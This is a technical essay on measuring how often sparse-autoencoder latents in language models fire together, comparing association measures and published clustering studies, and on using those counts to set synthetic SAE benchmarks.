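# Measuring how sparse-autoencoder latents fire together, and using the measurements to set synthetic benchmarks

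## Sparse autoencoders, co-firing counts and synthetic test data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, whereas a dictionary entry often responds to something a person can name, such as commas, dogs or female names. Some pairs of entries nearly always fire together and others never do. Anyone with a trained SAE and enough text can count how often each pair fires together.

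A second line of work needs the same kind of numbers. To test whether SAEs recover the right things, researchers also train them on artificial activations built from parts the researchers chose. They have to set how often each part appears and which other parts appear with it, and they have mostly guessed these values.

### What an SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer holds one vector of numbers, the activation, for each token. An SAE takes one such vector x and handles it in three steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a bias e, which gives one score for every dictionary entry. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies the surviving scores f by a second matrix D, adds a bias d, and so produces an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

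f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space. If three entries are nonzero, with scores 4, 2.5 and 1, the reconstruction is 4 times the first entry's direction, plus 2.5 times the second's, plus the third's, plus the bias. Training adjusts both matrices over a very large number of tokens until x̂ is close to x. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its score and its direction. It is active, or "fires", when its score is above zero.

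SAE designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. The ReLU version sets negative scores to zero and adds a training penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Their TopK version keeps the k highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may have a single active latent and another more than 80. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly. The Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features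 with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, which encourages the first latents to represent general concepts.

The autoencoder's design affects any later count of co-firing. TopK keeps exactly k latents active on every token, so when one latent fires, fewer others can. The covariances between different latents must therefore have a negative sum, whatever the language model is doing.

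*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides public JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides public TopK SAEs for seven Qwen models.

### A latent is not a feature

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a language model represents concepts as directions and builds its activations by adding a few of them together. A feature is one of the directions the model itself uses. If the directions overlap slightly, a model can hold many more features than its activation vector has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it is why an SAE's dictionary needs far more entries than the vector has dimensions.

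A latent is a component that an SAE learns in training, and a feature is a property that the latent may or may not capture. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms the same way. Latents can fail to match features in several familiar ways. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents. A wide dictionary may have latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general. A latent for female names may not fire on "Lily" because a separate Lily latent fires instead (absorption), and one latent may represent "red triangle" where the model represents "red" and "triangle" separately.

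There is also no simple test for whether latents from two SAEs are the same. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two such latents can have identical directions but never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. Either can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide more hopeful evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that true, "atomic" features exist and derive the prediction that larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common, and keep those that smaller dictionaries found. On two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector), about 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4K had a match in every larger size up to 131K. Real features would produce this result, but it isn't proof, because a stable artefact of the training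 objective would persist too. A count of latents would also include the 30% without such matches and treat them the same as the rest. Peng and colleagues also note that the true number of features is unknown.

### Width, L0 and firing rate

The width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing rates of all latents sum to L0, so the average rate is L0 divided by width. The narrowest SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have 32,768 latents. In the sparser variant, 50 of them are active on each token, so the average latent fires on about one token in 655.

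Latents vary widely in how often they fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that such latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80. Yet 70 of them would account for, on average, at least seven of the latents active on each token. At the other extreme are dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not fired in 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of a dictionary died without countermeasures, so the number of latents in use can be far smaller than the dictionary's width.

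### From text to counts

The language model processes a text, and the SAE encodes the model's activation at each token. Recording 1 for each active latent and 0 for each silent one gives a binary firing matrix F, with a row for each token and a column for each latent. The sum of a column is a single count, the number of tokens on which that latent fired. A pair count is the number of tokens on which two latents both fired. The matrix product FᵀF contains all of these counts, with single counts on the diagonal and pair counts everywhere else.

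A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. A token with 50 active latents adds one co-firing to each of 1,225 pairs, so a million tokens yield about 1.2 billion co-firings, an average of just over two per pair. A million tokens is therefore a small sample for all but the frequent or strongly linked pairs.

Counting how often latents fire together requires choosing a threshold for firing and a window within which two firings count as joint. The threshold is usually zero, but *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) requires an activation above 1, and *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each latent. The window can be a single token, a block of 256 tokens (as in Li and colleagues), a sentence, a chapter, or a whole document, as in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang,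 Sun and colleagues, 2026). The window affects the counts because two latents can both fire in every chapter of a textbook without ever firing on the same token. With any window, a yes-or-no matrix ignores activation strength, so a latent that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one firing at full strength.

### One pair, worked through

Take 1,000,000 tokens. Latent A fires on 10,000 of them, latent B on 2,000, and both fire on 1,500. These numbers fill a 2-by-2 table:

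| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| A silent | 500 | 989,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

N is the number of tokens, a and b are the numbers of tokens on which latents A and B fire, and c is the number on which both fire. If A and B fired independently, we would expect 1% of B's firings to land on A's tokens, because A is active on 1% of all tokens. The expected value of c is therefore ab/N, which is 20 here. The observed value is 1,500.

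Every common measure of association can be calculated from N, a, b and c. Li and colleagues give formulas for Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi, while Jiang and colleagues discuss the ratio behind lift, its normalised logarithm, and the conditional shares listed here as containment. The last column shows the maximum of each measure at these firing rates, reached when all 2,000 of B's firings coincide with A's.

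| Measure | Formula | A and B | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | cN / (ab) | 75 | 100 |
| Jaccard similarity | c / (a + b − c) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Dice score | 2c / (a + b) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Overlap coefficient | c / min(a, b) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Containment, share of B's firings with A | c / b | 0.75 | 1 |
| Containment, share of A's firings with B | c / a | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Phi coefficient | (cN − ab) / √(a(N − a) · b(N − b)) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
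| Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) | log(cN / (ab)) / log(N / c) | 0.66 | 0.74 |

So A and B are strongly linked (75 times chance), weakly similar (0.14) and moderately correlated (0.33), all on the same evidence.

Lift compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance, but it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Suppose that, in a sample of a million tokens, two latents fire on ten tokens each and coincide once. Independence predicts 0.0001 co-firings, so the lift is 10,000, based on a single token. Coincidences like this will be at the top of a list of pairs ranked by lift. For frequent latents, lift is capped at a low value. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens cannot have a lift above 10 with any other latent.

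Taking the logarithm and normalising it gives NPMI, which runs from −1 for pairs that never fire together, through 0 at independence, to 1 for pairs that always fire together. This limits the range of scores, but the pair that fired together once still scores 0.67, slightly above the 0.66 for A and B, which fired together 1,500 times.

Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a quarter of all tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of one seventh, the same as A and B. Unequal firing rates also limit the similarity. Even if B fired only where A does, it would be just 0.20. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so it always ranks pairs in the same order and reporting both adds no information.

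Containment is the only measure in the table with a direction. A fires on three quarters of the tokens where B fires, but B fires on only 15% of the tokens where A fires. A general concept and a special case of it would produce a pattern like this. On the 500 tokens where B fires alone, B may not be a special case of A, or it may be one and the A latent fails to fire because of absorption. Containment also ignores base rates, as Jiang and colleagues note. A latent active on 75% of all tokens would contain about 75% of the firings of any unrelated latent. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two containments, but it doesn't show which direction that containment runs.

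Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of zeros and ones. Its values are hard to interpret without knowing its limits, which depend on the firing rates. At these rates phi cannot exceed 0.45, so 0.33 is about three quarters of the maximum. A bigger problem is that phi stays close to zero even when two rare latents never fire together. If A and B had never fired together, phi would be −0.0045, which looks like no relation, although zero co-firings when twenty were expected would be unlikely to be chance.

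Li and colleagues also try the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of tokens on which either both latents fire or neither does. It is 0.991 for A and B, and would be 0.988 if they never fired together.

Readers who know N and the two single counts can convert a published measure into any other in the table, because each measure determines c, and c determines the rest. For example, a Jaccard similarity of one seventh with single counts of 10,000 and 2,000 means 1,500 co-firings. Readers can't make this conversion if a study publishes Jaccard values without firing rates.

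### Why researchers build synthetic data

Researchers can measure how well an SAE reconstructs a real model's activations, but they cannot check its latents against the model's true features, because those are unknown. Synthetic data makes this check possible because its designer chooses the feature directions. For each sample, a program called a generator selects which features fire and adds up their directions to produce an artificial activation. After training an SAE on these activations, the designer can compare its latents with the features one by one.

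*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, a failure that reconstruction alone would not have revealed. A much smaller test by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child could fire only if its parent did. In a standard SAE, the parent latent stopped firing whenever a child was active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree. Synthetic models can also test benchmarks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses one to check whether scores meant for real models rise and fall with true SAE quality.

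In experiments on synthetic data, researchers have to choose the number of features, how often each fires, and which ones fire together, and these choices can change the result. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs generally learned the best latents. When they made firing strengths vary more, however, the older ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty matched the true directions more closely than any other design. They say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the degree of hierarchy, because no one knows these quantities for a real language model.

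Generating synthetic data requires firing rates and correlations for features. Counts like those for A and B are an obvious source and could be used almost unchanged, but they describe latents rather than features.

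## Token-level co-occurrence graphs in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b

*Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a project from a 2024 summer research programme, extends the count in the table for latents A and B to every pair in whole dictionaries. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped the latents that fire together most, to find out whether researchers can interpret latents one at a time. When Clarke and colleagues sought funding to finish the work, Bloom compared SAEs to a microscope with scratches on its lens and described the project as a look at one of the scratches. Such flaws also matter for synthetic data based on these counts, because any flaw copied into the generator becomes part of the supposed ground truth.

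### The dictionaries and the count

Most of the evidence on width comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Clarke and colleagues used seven ReLU SAEs for its layer 8, each twice as wide as the one before, from 768 latents to 49,152. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that all seven were trained on 300 million tokens with the same L1 penalty. L0 was not held fixed, and it rose from 35.2 at the narrowest width to about 42 to 44 at widths of 3,072 and above.

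Clarke and colleagues also studied Google's Gemma-2-2b, using the public JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). They looked for clusters at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21 in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, and used layer 12 to compare other widths and L0 levels.

The GPT-2 count covers 2,048,000 tokens and treats latents as co-occurring when they are active on the same token. To reduce noise, a latent counts as active only if its activation is above 1.5. The number of active latents per token rises with SAE width and then settles at around 30. With the threshold at zero, L0 is 42 to 44, which suggests that the 1.5 threshold removes roughly the weakest 30% of firings.

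### From counts to clusters

A few latents are active on very many tokens, so raw co-occurrence counts would link them to almost every other latent. Clarke and colleagues therefore scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and built a graph with a node for each latent and edges weighted by the score. Nearly all the edges were weak, but there were so many that they kept the whole graph connected.

Deleting every edge below a cut-off split the graph into smaller connected groups, which are the clusters. The cut-off was found by binary search, which raises it when the largest group has more than 200 latents and lowers it otherwise. The search ends at the lowest cut-off that keeps the largest group to 200 latents or fewer. A latent with no remaining edges is called "isolated".

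Most latents end up isolated, but that is a weaker finding than independence, which is how the study's summary describes most latents. Latents A and B fire together 75 times as often as chance predicts, yet their Jaccard similarity is 0.14, so a cut-off of 0.2 would leave both isolated. If a rare latent fires on 200 tokens and a more general latent fires on those same tokens and 9,800 others, their similarity is only 0.02. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly because it gives less weight to cases where one latent's firings contain another's. This is reasonable for finding tight groups, but it removes much of the hierarchy that a benchmark designer might want to copy.

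*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* keeps the strongest neighbours of each latent instead of applying a single cut-off to the whole dictionary. Rare latents then keep some edges, but a latent with no real partners also gets neighbours.

The same search went wrong on Gemma. Language models often receive a special token at the start of each text, which carries no content. Clarke and colleagues found that this token caused strong co-occurrence, which led the search to a very high cut-off. The activation at the opening token is the same in every text, so the same latents fire there every time. An example shows how this can raise the cut-off. Suppose a sample has 2,000 texts, and 300 latents fire on all 2,000 opening tokens and on 1,000 scattered tokens each. Any two of them then have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5, even if they never fire together in ordinary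 text. The 300 form a block larger than the cap, and a cut-off high enough to break it up also removes most genuine clusters.

Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from SAE training and masked them in evaluation, so latents that fire on these tokens are responding to vectors the SAE never learned to encode. Clarke and colleagues dropped special tokens from the Gemma counts; the GPT-2 data had no beginning-of-sequence tokens. Co-firing measurements for a generator need the same exclusion, because otherwise the synthetic data will contain a block of features that always fire together for reasons unrelated to language.

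### Two clusters

One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" after an expression of quantity. Clarke and colleagues describe four of its latents, which respond to "one of", "one of" followed by a number, "some of" and "all of". The "one of" latent is a hub that is active in every case, even when the text has "some of" or "all of", so its label is too narrow. The other three are active only in some cases. When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, the text tends to have "most of" or "many of". When the "all of" latent fires with the latent for "one of" plus a number, the text tends to have "each of" or "both of".

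The phrase's meaning also varies with the latents' relative activation strength, and is closer to "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger and to "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, but its categories were more distinct, with less mixing.

The other cluster comes from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, at width 24,576. Its five latents fire mostly inside the random-looking strings at the end of social-media links, on tokens of one or two characters. Four of them fire at different distances from the start of the string, while the fifth fires mainly on lower-case letters. Since the strings are about ten characters long, the latents together seem to locate a token more precisely than they could if each represented a single position. Clarke and colleagues did not test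 how accurately position can be recovered.

They found these examples by plotting the latent activations of clusters and looking for patterns that made sense. The Gemma search covered clusters of five to seven latents. The examples show that such groups exist, but not how common they are.

Clusters can also lack an expected member. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, latents for the number words from "two" upwards form a cluster that excludes the latent for "one", even though that latent's direction is the closest of any latent's to a direction trained to detect number words. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the missing "one". Similarly, a cluster of months in GPT-2 Small has no latent for May. Grouping latents by co-firing can therefore produce different clusters from grouping them by direction.

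### Composition or ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues offer two explanations for why latents fire together. One is composition, where each latent represents part of a meaning, as the latents for "some of" and "all of" do for "most of". The other is ambiguity, where the latents represent different possible readings of the same word. Their main example is a cluster of five latents for "how" in GPT-2 Small, which covers degree ("how difficult this is"), manner and questions. When the meaning is clear, the latents for that use fire. A phrase such as "how I train you", which could begin a question or a statement, activates latents for more than one use.

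Composition and ambiguity should respond differently to dictionary width. Composition should fade in a wide dictionary, which has room for a separate latent for each position in a link or each combination of quantities. Ambiguity might persist or even increase, because a wider dictionary has more latents for fine shades of meaning, all of them relevant to an unclear word. Clarke and colleagues set out this reasoning but did not sort the clusters by type at each width, so an overall decline cannot show how each type changed.

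A later paper, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), compares SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on words that have two senses. At the first layer tested, 31.7% of the latents active on a word failed to distinguish its senses in the narrower dictionary and 32.6% in the wider one. At the last layer, the figures were 28.9% and 25.9%. The fourfold increase in width did little to reduce this ambiguity, which fits the idea that ambiguity persists, though a latent that fires on both senses may represent the word itself. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of natural text and found that the set of active latents did not change to match. Latents in the hand-picked quantifier cluster compose neatly, but latents may not do so in general.

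### Does co-firing really decline with width?

Clarke and colleagues report that in the GPT-2 dictionaries, the co-occurrence rate per pair falls steadily as width grows. At each width, observed rates vary more than independence predicts. Many pairs fire together much less often than expected, and some fire together more often, though these become rarer in wide dictionaries. Clusters also shrink as width grows, and the share of latents that belong to one falls before levelling off. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that latents in large SAEs are mostly independent.

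The first result is almost entirely arithmetic, because the average number of co-firings per pair doesn't depend on which latents fire together. Thirty active latents form 435 pairs on each token, whatever the width, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the width. Over 2,048,000 tokens, the average pair in the 768-latent dictionary must fire together about 3,025 times. At width 49,152 the average is 0.74, about 4,100 times lower. After accounting for the rise in L0 that Leask and colleagues list, the drop is about 2,800-fold.

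The table follows two unrelated latents with average firing rates, assuming 30 active latents per token throughout.

| Width | Firings per latent | Co-firings expected by chance | Jaccard similarity by chance | 200 latents as a share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 80,000 | 3,125 | 0.020 | 26% |
| 6,144 | 10,000 | 49 | 0.0024 | 3.3% |
| 49,152 | 1,250 | 0.76 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |

As width grows, the co-occurrence count expected under independence falls as fast as the average observed count, so comparing the two removes the effect of width. But the comparison has to be made pair by pair. At any width, if exactly 30 latents fire on every token, the average observed count is about 97% of the expected one. If the number of active latents varies around 30 with a standard deviation of 15, the average observed count is about 1.2 times the expected one. The average therefore reflects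 how much the number of active latents varies between tokens, and only the spread around it gives information about particular pairs.

The spread of observed counts is also hard to interpret in wide dictionaries. At width 768, chance would move a count of 3,125 by about 56, or 2%, so any larger departure is meaningful. At width 49,152, two unrelated latents with average firing rates would have no co-firings in 47% of cases and two or more in 18%. Clarke and colleagues compare the distribution of observed counts with that of expected values, which contain no sampling noise, so the observed counts in a wide dictionary would look more spread out even if every latent were independent. Their finding is secure for the narrow dictionaries and for frequent latents. For rare latents in the wide ones, a count of zero is almost no evidence, and only pairs with many co-firings are informative.

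The cap of 200 latents per cluster can also make clusters shrink as the dictionary widens, even if latents relate to one another in the same way. A group of 200 is about a quarter of the narrowest dictionary but only one latent in 250 of the widest, so the search cuts each graph at a different Jaccard value and fragments it to a different degree. When edges join nodes at random, one giant group starts to form once nodes have more than one edge on average. A graph of 768 nodes can go past that point and still satisfy the cap, while a graph of 49,152 has to stop short of it. Standard results for random graphs put the mean cluster size, excluding isolated nodes, at about six for the smaller graph and about four for the larger.

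A shuffled control would help. One could permute each latent's firings across tokens, which keeps its firing rate but destroys its relations to other latents, then repeat the count and the search at every width. Whatever remained after subtracting the shuffled result from the real one would be a width effect worth explaining.

The L0 result is better supported. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found that mean cluster size falls as L0 falls. The layer 12 SAEs with about 16,000 latents range in L0 from 22 to 445. The number of active pairs per token differs by a factor of more than 400 across that range, so raw pair rates are again unhelpful. But these SAEs all have the same width, so the cap is the same share of every dictionary, and in a random graph it would give the same cluster size at every L0. The cleaner quantifier cluster at an L0 of 22 is also consistent with the result.

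I would still expect some real decline with width, for reasons that have little to do with independence.

*Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) attributes the decline to feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a narrow SAE becomes several specific latents in a wide one. It adds that latents co-occur more often than chance even in large SAEs. Leask and colleagues describe the opposite of splitting, in which separate "blue" and "square" latents in a narrow SAE merge into a single "blue square" latent in a wide one.

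The L1 penalty rewards combining features that fire together into one latent. If "blue" has an activation of 3 and "square" an activation of 4, in perpendicular directions, the penalty is proportional to 7. One latent pointing along their sum reproduces the same vector with an activation of 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that, with enough width, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, so no latents fire together. The language model's "blue" and "square" features would still fire together in that case. Less co-firing among latents is therefore weak evidence of less co-firing among features.

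### Measurements on later dictionaries

The closest later measurement supports the wide spread but doesn't settle the width question. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, and computed the phi coefficient for all of the roughly 209 million pairs of latents over 35 million tokens. Levinson gave each latent a fixed threshold, matched to its firing rate under BatchTopK, so that whether it fired on a token didn't depend on the rest of the batch.

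About 75.7% of pairs had a negative phi. The median was about −0.0005, and the strongest positive pairs reached about 0.13. For two latents that each fire at the average rate, a phi of −0.0005 means they fire together about 16% less often than chance, and 0.13 means about 42 times as often as chance. The sample is large enough to rule out noise as the main cause. If the latents were independent and tokens were independent draws, the mean absolute phi would be about 0.00014. It was 0.00227 in Levinson's baseline SAE, about sixteen times as high, and averaged 0.00215 across four other SAEs trained without the new method. The result differs by only about 6% between runs.

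Levinson attributes the many small negative values to sparsity. If so, they are partly an artifact of the SAE, and a designer who copied them into a generator as if the features really tended not to occur together would be reproducing that artifact.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used Gemma-2-2b and the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents, but for a different purpose, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They connected latents in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a single prompt, leaving out the opening token. They also removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, a blunter way to handle over-connected latents than Jaccard similarity.

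They then silenced the group for one country and amplified the group for another, which made the model answer about the second country in 96% of cases on average. The average was 48% for a similar swap between verbs. Groups of co-firing latents can evidently affect the model's output, which Clarke and colleagues had not tested. But correlations within a handful of prompts don't show how often latents fire together in ordinary text, so the study provides no co-firing rates for a generator to match.

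### Numbers for a generator

The average co-occurrence rate doesn't need its own setting, because a generator with a given number of features and a given L0 reproduces it almost automatically. Cluster sizes and the share of isolated latents are unsuitable as settings because they depend on the cap, the width and the sample size, but they could still serve as a check. If an SAE trained on synthetic data has the same width as the real one, and both go through the same counting procedure with the same cap, their clusters should be similar in size.

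The raw quantities behind the graph are more useful: the firing rate of each latent and the co-firing count of each pair, measured for one dictionary at a stated threshold, with special tokens removed. A designer can use them to compute how far each pair departs from chance, then set the generator to produce the same distribution of departures. Levinson's distribution of phi is the closest to a ready-made target, subject to the reservation about its negative side.

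Sample size limits how rare a co-firing can be and still be measured. If 30 latents are active per token at width 49,152, two average latents would be expected to co-fire ten times by chance in about 27 million tokens, thirteen times the GPT-2 sample. With fewer tokens, a designer can trust the measurements for strong positive pairs and frequent latents, but has to make assumptions about the rest.

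Counts also leave out activation strength, so a generator that matched every count but drew the strengths independently would lose the distinction between "many of" and "almost all of".

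## Document-level clusters and the choice of measure and window

Latents for the words "def" and "return" will seldom fire on the same token, but they will fire in many of the same Python files. Token-level counts like those of Clarke and colleagues miss such pairs. Li and colleagues used a wider window to catch them, then checked whether latents that fire in the same documents also have similar directions.

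### Two halves of a dictionary

Li and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They recorded the firings of a layer 12 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They took one stretch of up to 1,024 tokens from each document and cut it into blocks of 256, which gives at most 200,000 blocks. Two latents co-occur in a block if each has an activation above 1 on at least one token in it.

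They converted the counts into affinity scores with five measures (simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi) and ran spectral clustering on each set of scores. Spectral clustering treats the scores as edge weights in a graph and looks for a division into k groups with little weight between groups relative to the weight within them. It approximates this division using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the scores. The researcher chooses k, so with k = 2 the method would return two groups even from a dictionary that had none. It also assigns every latent to a group, so none is left "isolated", as some are in the graphs of Clarke and colleagues.

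With phi and k = 2, the dictionary splits into roughly equal halves, one more active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With k = 3, the English half mostly divides into a group for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and a group for long scientific papers. To label the groups, Li and colleagues recorded which group had the largest share of its latents firing in each block from 10,000 documents, and compared this with The Pile's source labels. The code-and-mathematics group appears with all five measures.

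### Comparing the groups with decoder directions

The clustering does not use the latents' decoder directions, so Li and colleagues used those directions to check it in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information. This score measures how much knowing a latent's group in one clustering helps predict its group in the other. It is about 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones. Second, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. They scored it on the remaining 20% by balanced accuracy, which gives every group equal weight regardless of size.

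Li and colleagues built a null model for each test. For the mutual information, they shuffled the geometric labels among the latents. For the regression, they replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors. The phi-based groups beat these null models by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively.

Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely co-firing and direction agree. With 16,384 latents in two equal groups, shuffling changes the adjusted mutual information by only about 0.00006. A score of 0.06 would therefore be enough to reach 954 standard deviations, even though a perfect match would score 1.

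Some agreement should also follow from how an SAE works. A latent's encoder direction usually resembles its decoder direction, so two latents with similar directions often fire on the same tokens, and therefore in the same blocks. Random directions remove both this effect and any arrangement by topic, so a better match than random directions give doesn't show which of the two produced it. Leaving out co-occurrences on the same token would give a stricter test.

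The random-direction null model also describes much synthetic data, including that of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In such data, features that fire together have directions no more similar than those of other features, so the regression would do no better than chance on the true features. If the link between co-firing and direction in Gemma-2-2b holds for features as well as latents, a realistic generator has to give co-firing features somewhat similar directions.

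### Why phi might fit best

Phi matched the geometry best in both tests. Li and colleagues give no reason, but the width of the window suggests one.

A latent with the average firing rate in this dictionary fires on one token in 400. If its firings were scattered evenly, it would appear in about 47% of blocks. The true share is lower because real firings bunch together and the threshold of 1 removes the weak ones. Two unrelated latents that each appear in 47% of blocks have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.31, compared with about 0.001 at the token level. Dice is inflated in the same way, and so is the overlap coefficient, which also ignores base rates. Simple matching scores depend on how rare the latents are. Two unrelated latents have an expected score of about 0.90 if each appears in 5% of blocks, but only 0.50 if each appears in half of them. Of the five measures, only phi has an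 expected score of zero for every unrelated pair.

The wide window also lets phi detect when rare latents fire together less often than chance. For two average latents, phi would be −0.0025 if they never fired on the same token, but −0.90 if they never fired in the same block.

If correction for chance is the whole explanation, NPMI, the measure Jiang and colleagues prefer, should do about as well, but Li and colleagues didn't try it. Alternatively, correlation itself may shape the directions.

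Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on windows of Wikipedia text. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records which of 10,000 common words appear there. The autoencoder gives each word i a direction wᵢ and compresses the whole sample into a much shorter vector. Before a final ReLU, its reconstruction of word i is

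‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the other words. The sum is interference, which earlier work on superposition mostly treated as noise to suppress. But if "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, similar directions let each word help to reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues found that in 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

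Without the ReLU, the best solution projects the data onto the top principal components of the words' covariance, so the dot products between directions follow the correlations between words. With the ReLU, words still clustered by meaning when the compressed vector had 200 entries. The clusters weakened at 800 entries and returned when training penalised large weights.

Phi is a correlation, so it suits geometry of this kind. The argument applies only loosely to Gemma, because a language model isn't trained to reconstruct lists of words, and its features interfere when they are active on the same token, which may not happen even if they are active in the same block. Repeating the two tests with NPMI would help to separate the explanations. If NPMI did as well as phi, that would favour correction for chance, and if it did clearly worse, that would favour correlation.

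### From one token to a whole chapter

When two latents fire on the same token, both describe that token, as the "some of" and "all of" latents did. If they fire in the same block or document but on different tokens, they usually share a topic, genre or format.

Jiang and colleagues take each latent's maximum activation over a whole document, using an SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, and score pairs of latents by NPMI. To find surprising pairs, they keep those with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels. In 5,000 texts from The Pile, latents for question-and-answer writing co-occurred with latents for software because of StackExchange-style discussions. Latents for biography co-occurred with latents for categories because Wikipedia articles list their categories.

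These pairs reflect The Pile as much as Llama. Jiang and colleagues also planted ten artificial texts among 990 real ones, with odd combinations such as Croatian and emojis, and recovered the planted pairs from the counts even though the artificial texts were only 1% of the documents. A designer who copies document-level statistics therefore also copies the mix of the corpus, and the main division that Li and colleagues found might not appear in a corpus without code.

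Wide windows also pick up pairs of latents that fire together for reasons unrelated to topic. Jiang and colleagues found that some latents share documents mainly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive ones. Either the two latents stand for one concept under different labels, or a rare token triggers both. They filter these pairs out as trivial. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes, for example, a link between a "yellow" latent and a "national parks" latent that comes mostly from sentences about Yellowstone. The block counts of Li and colleagues include such pairs. To isolate topic, one could count a block only when the two latents fire some distance apart within it.

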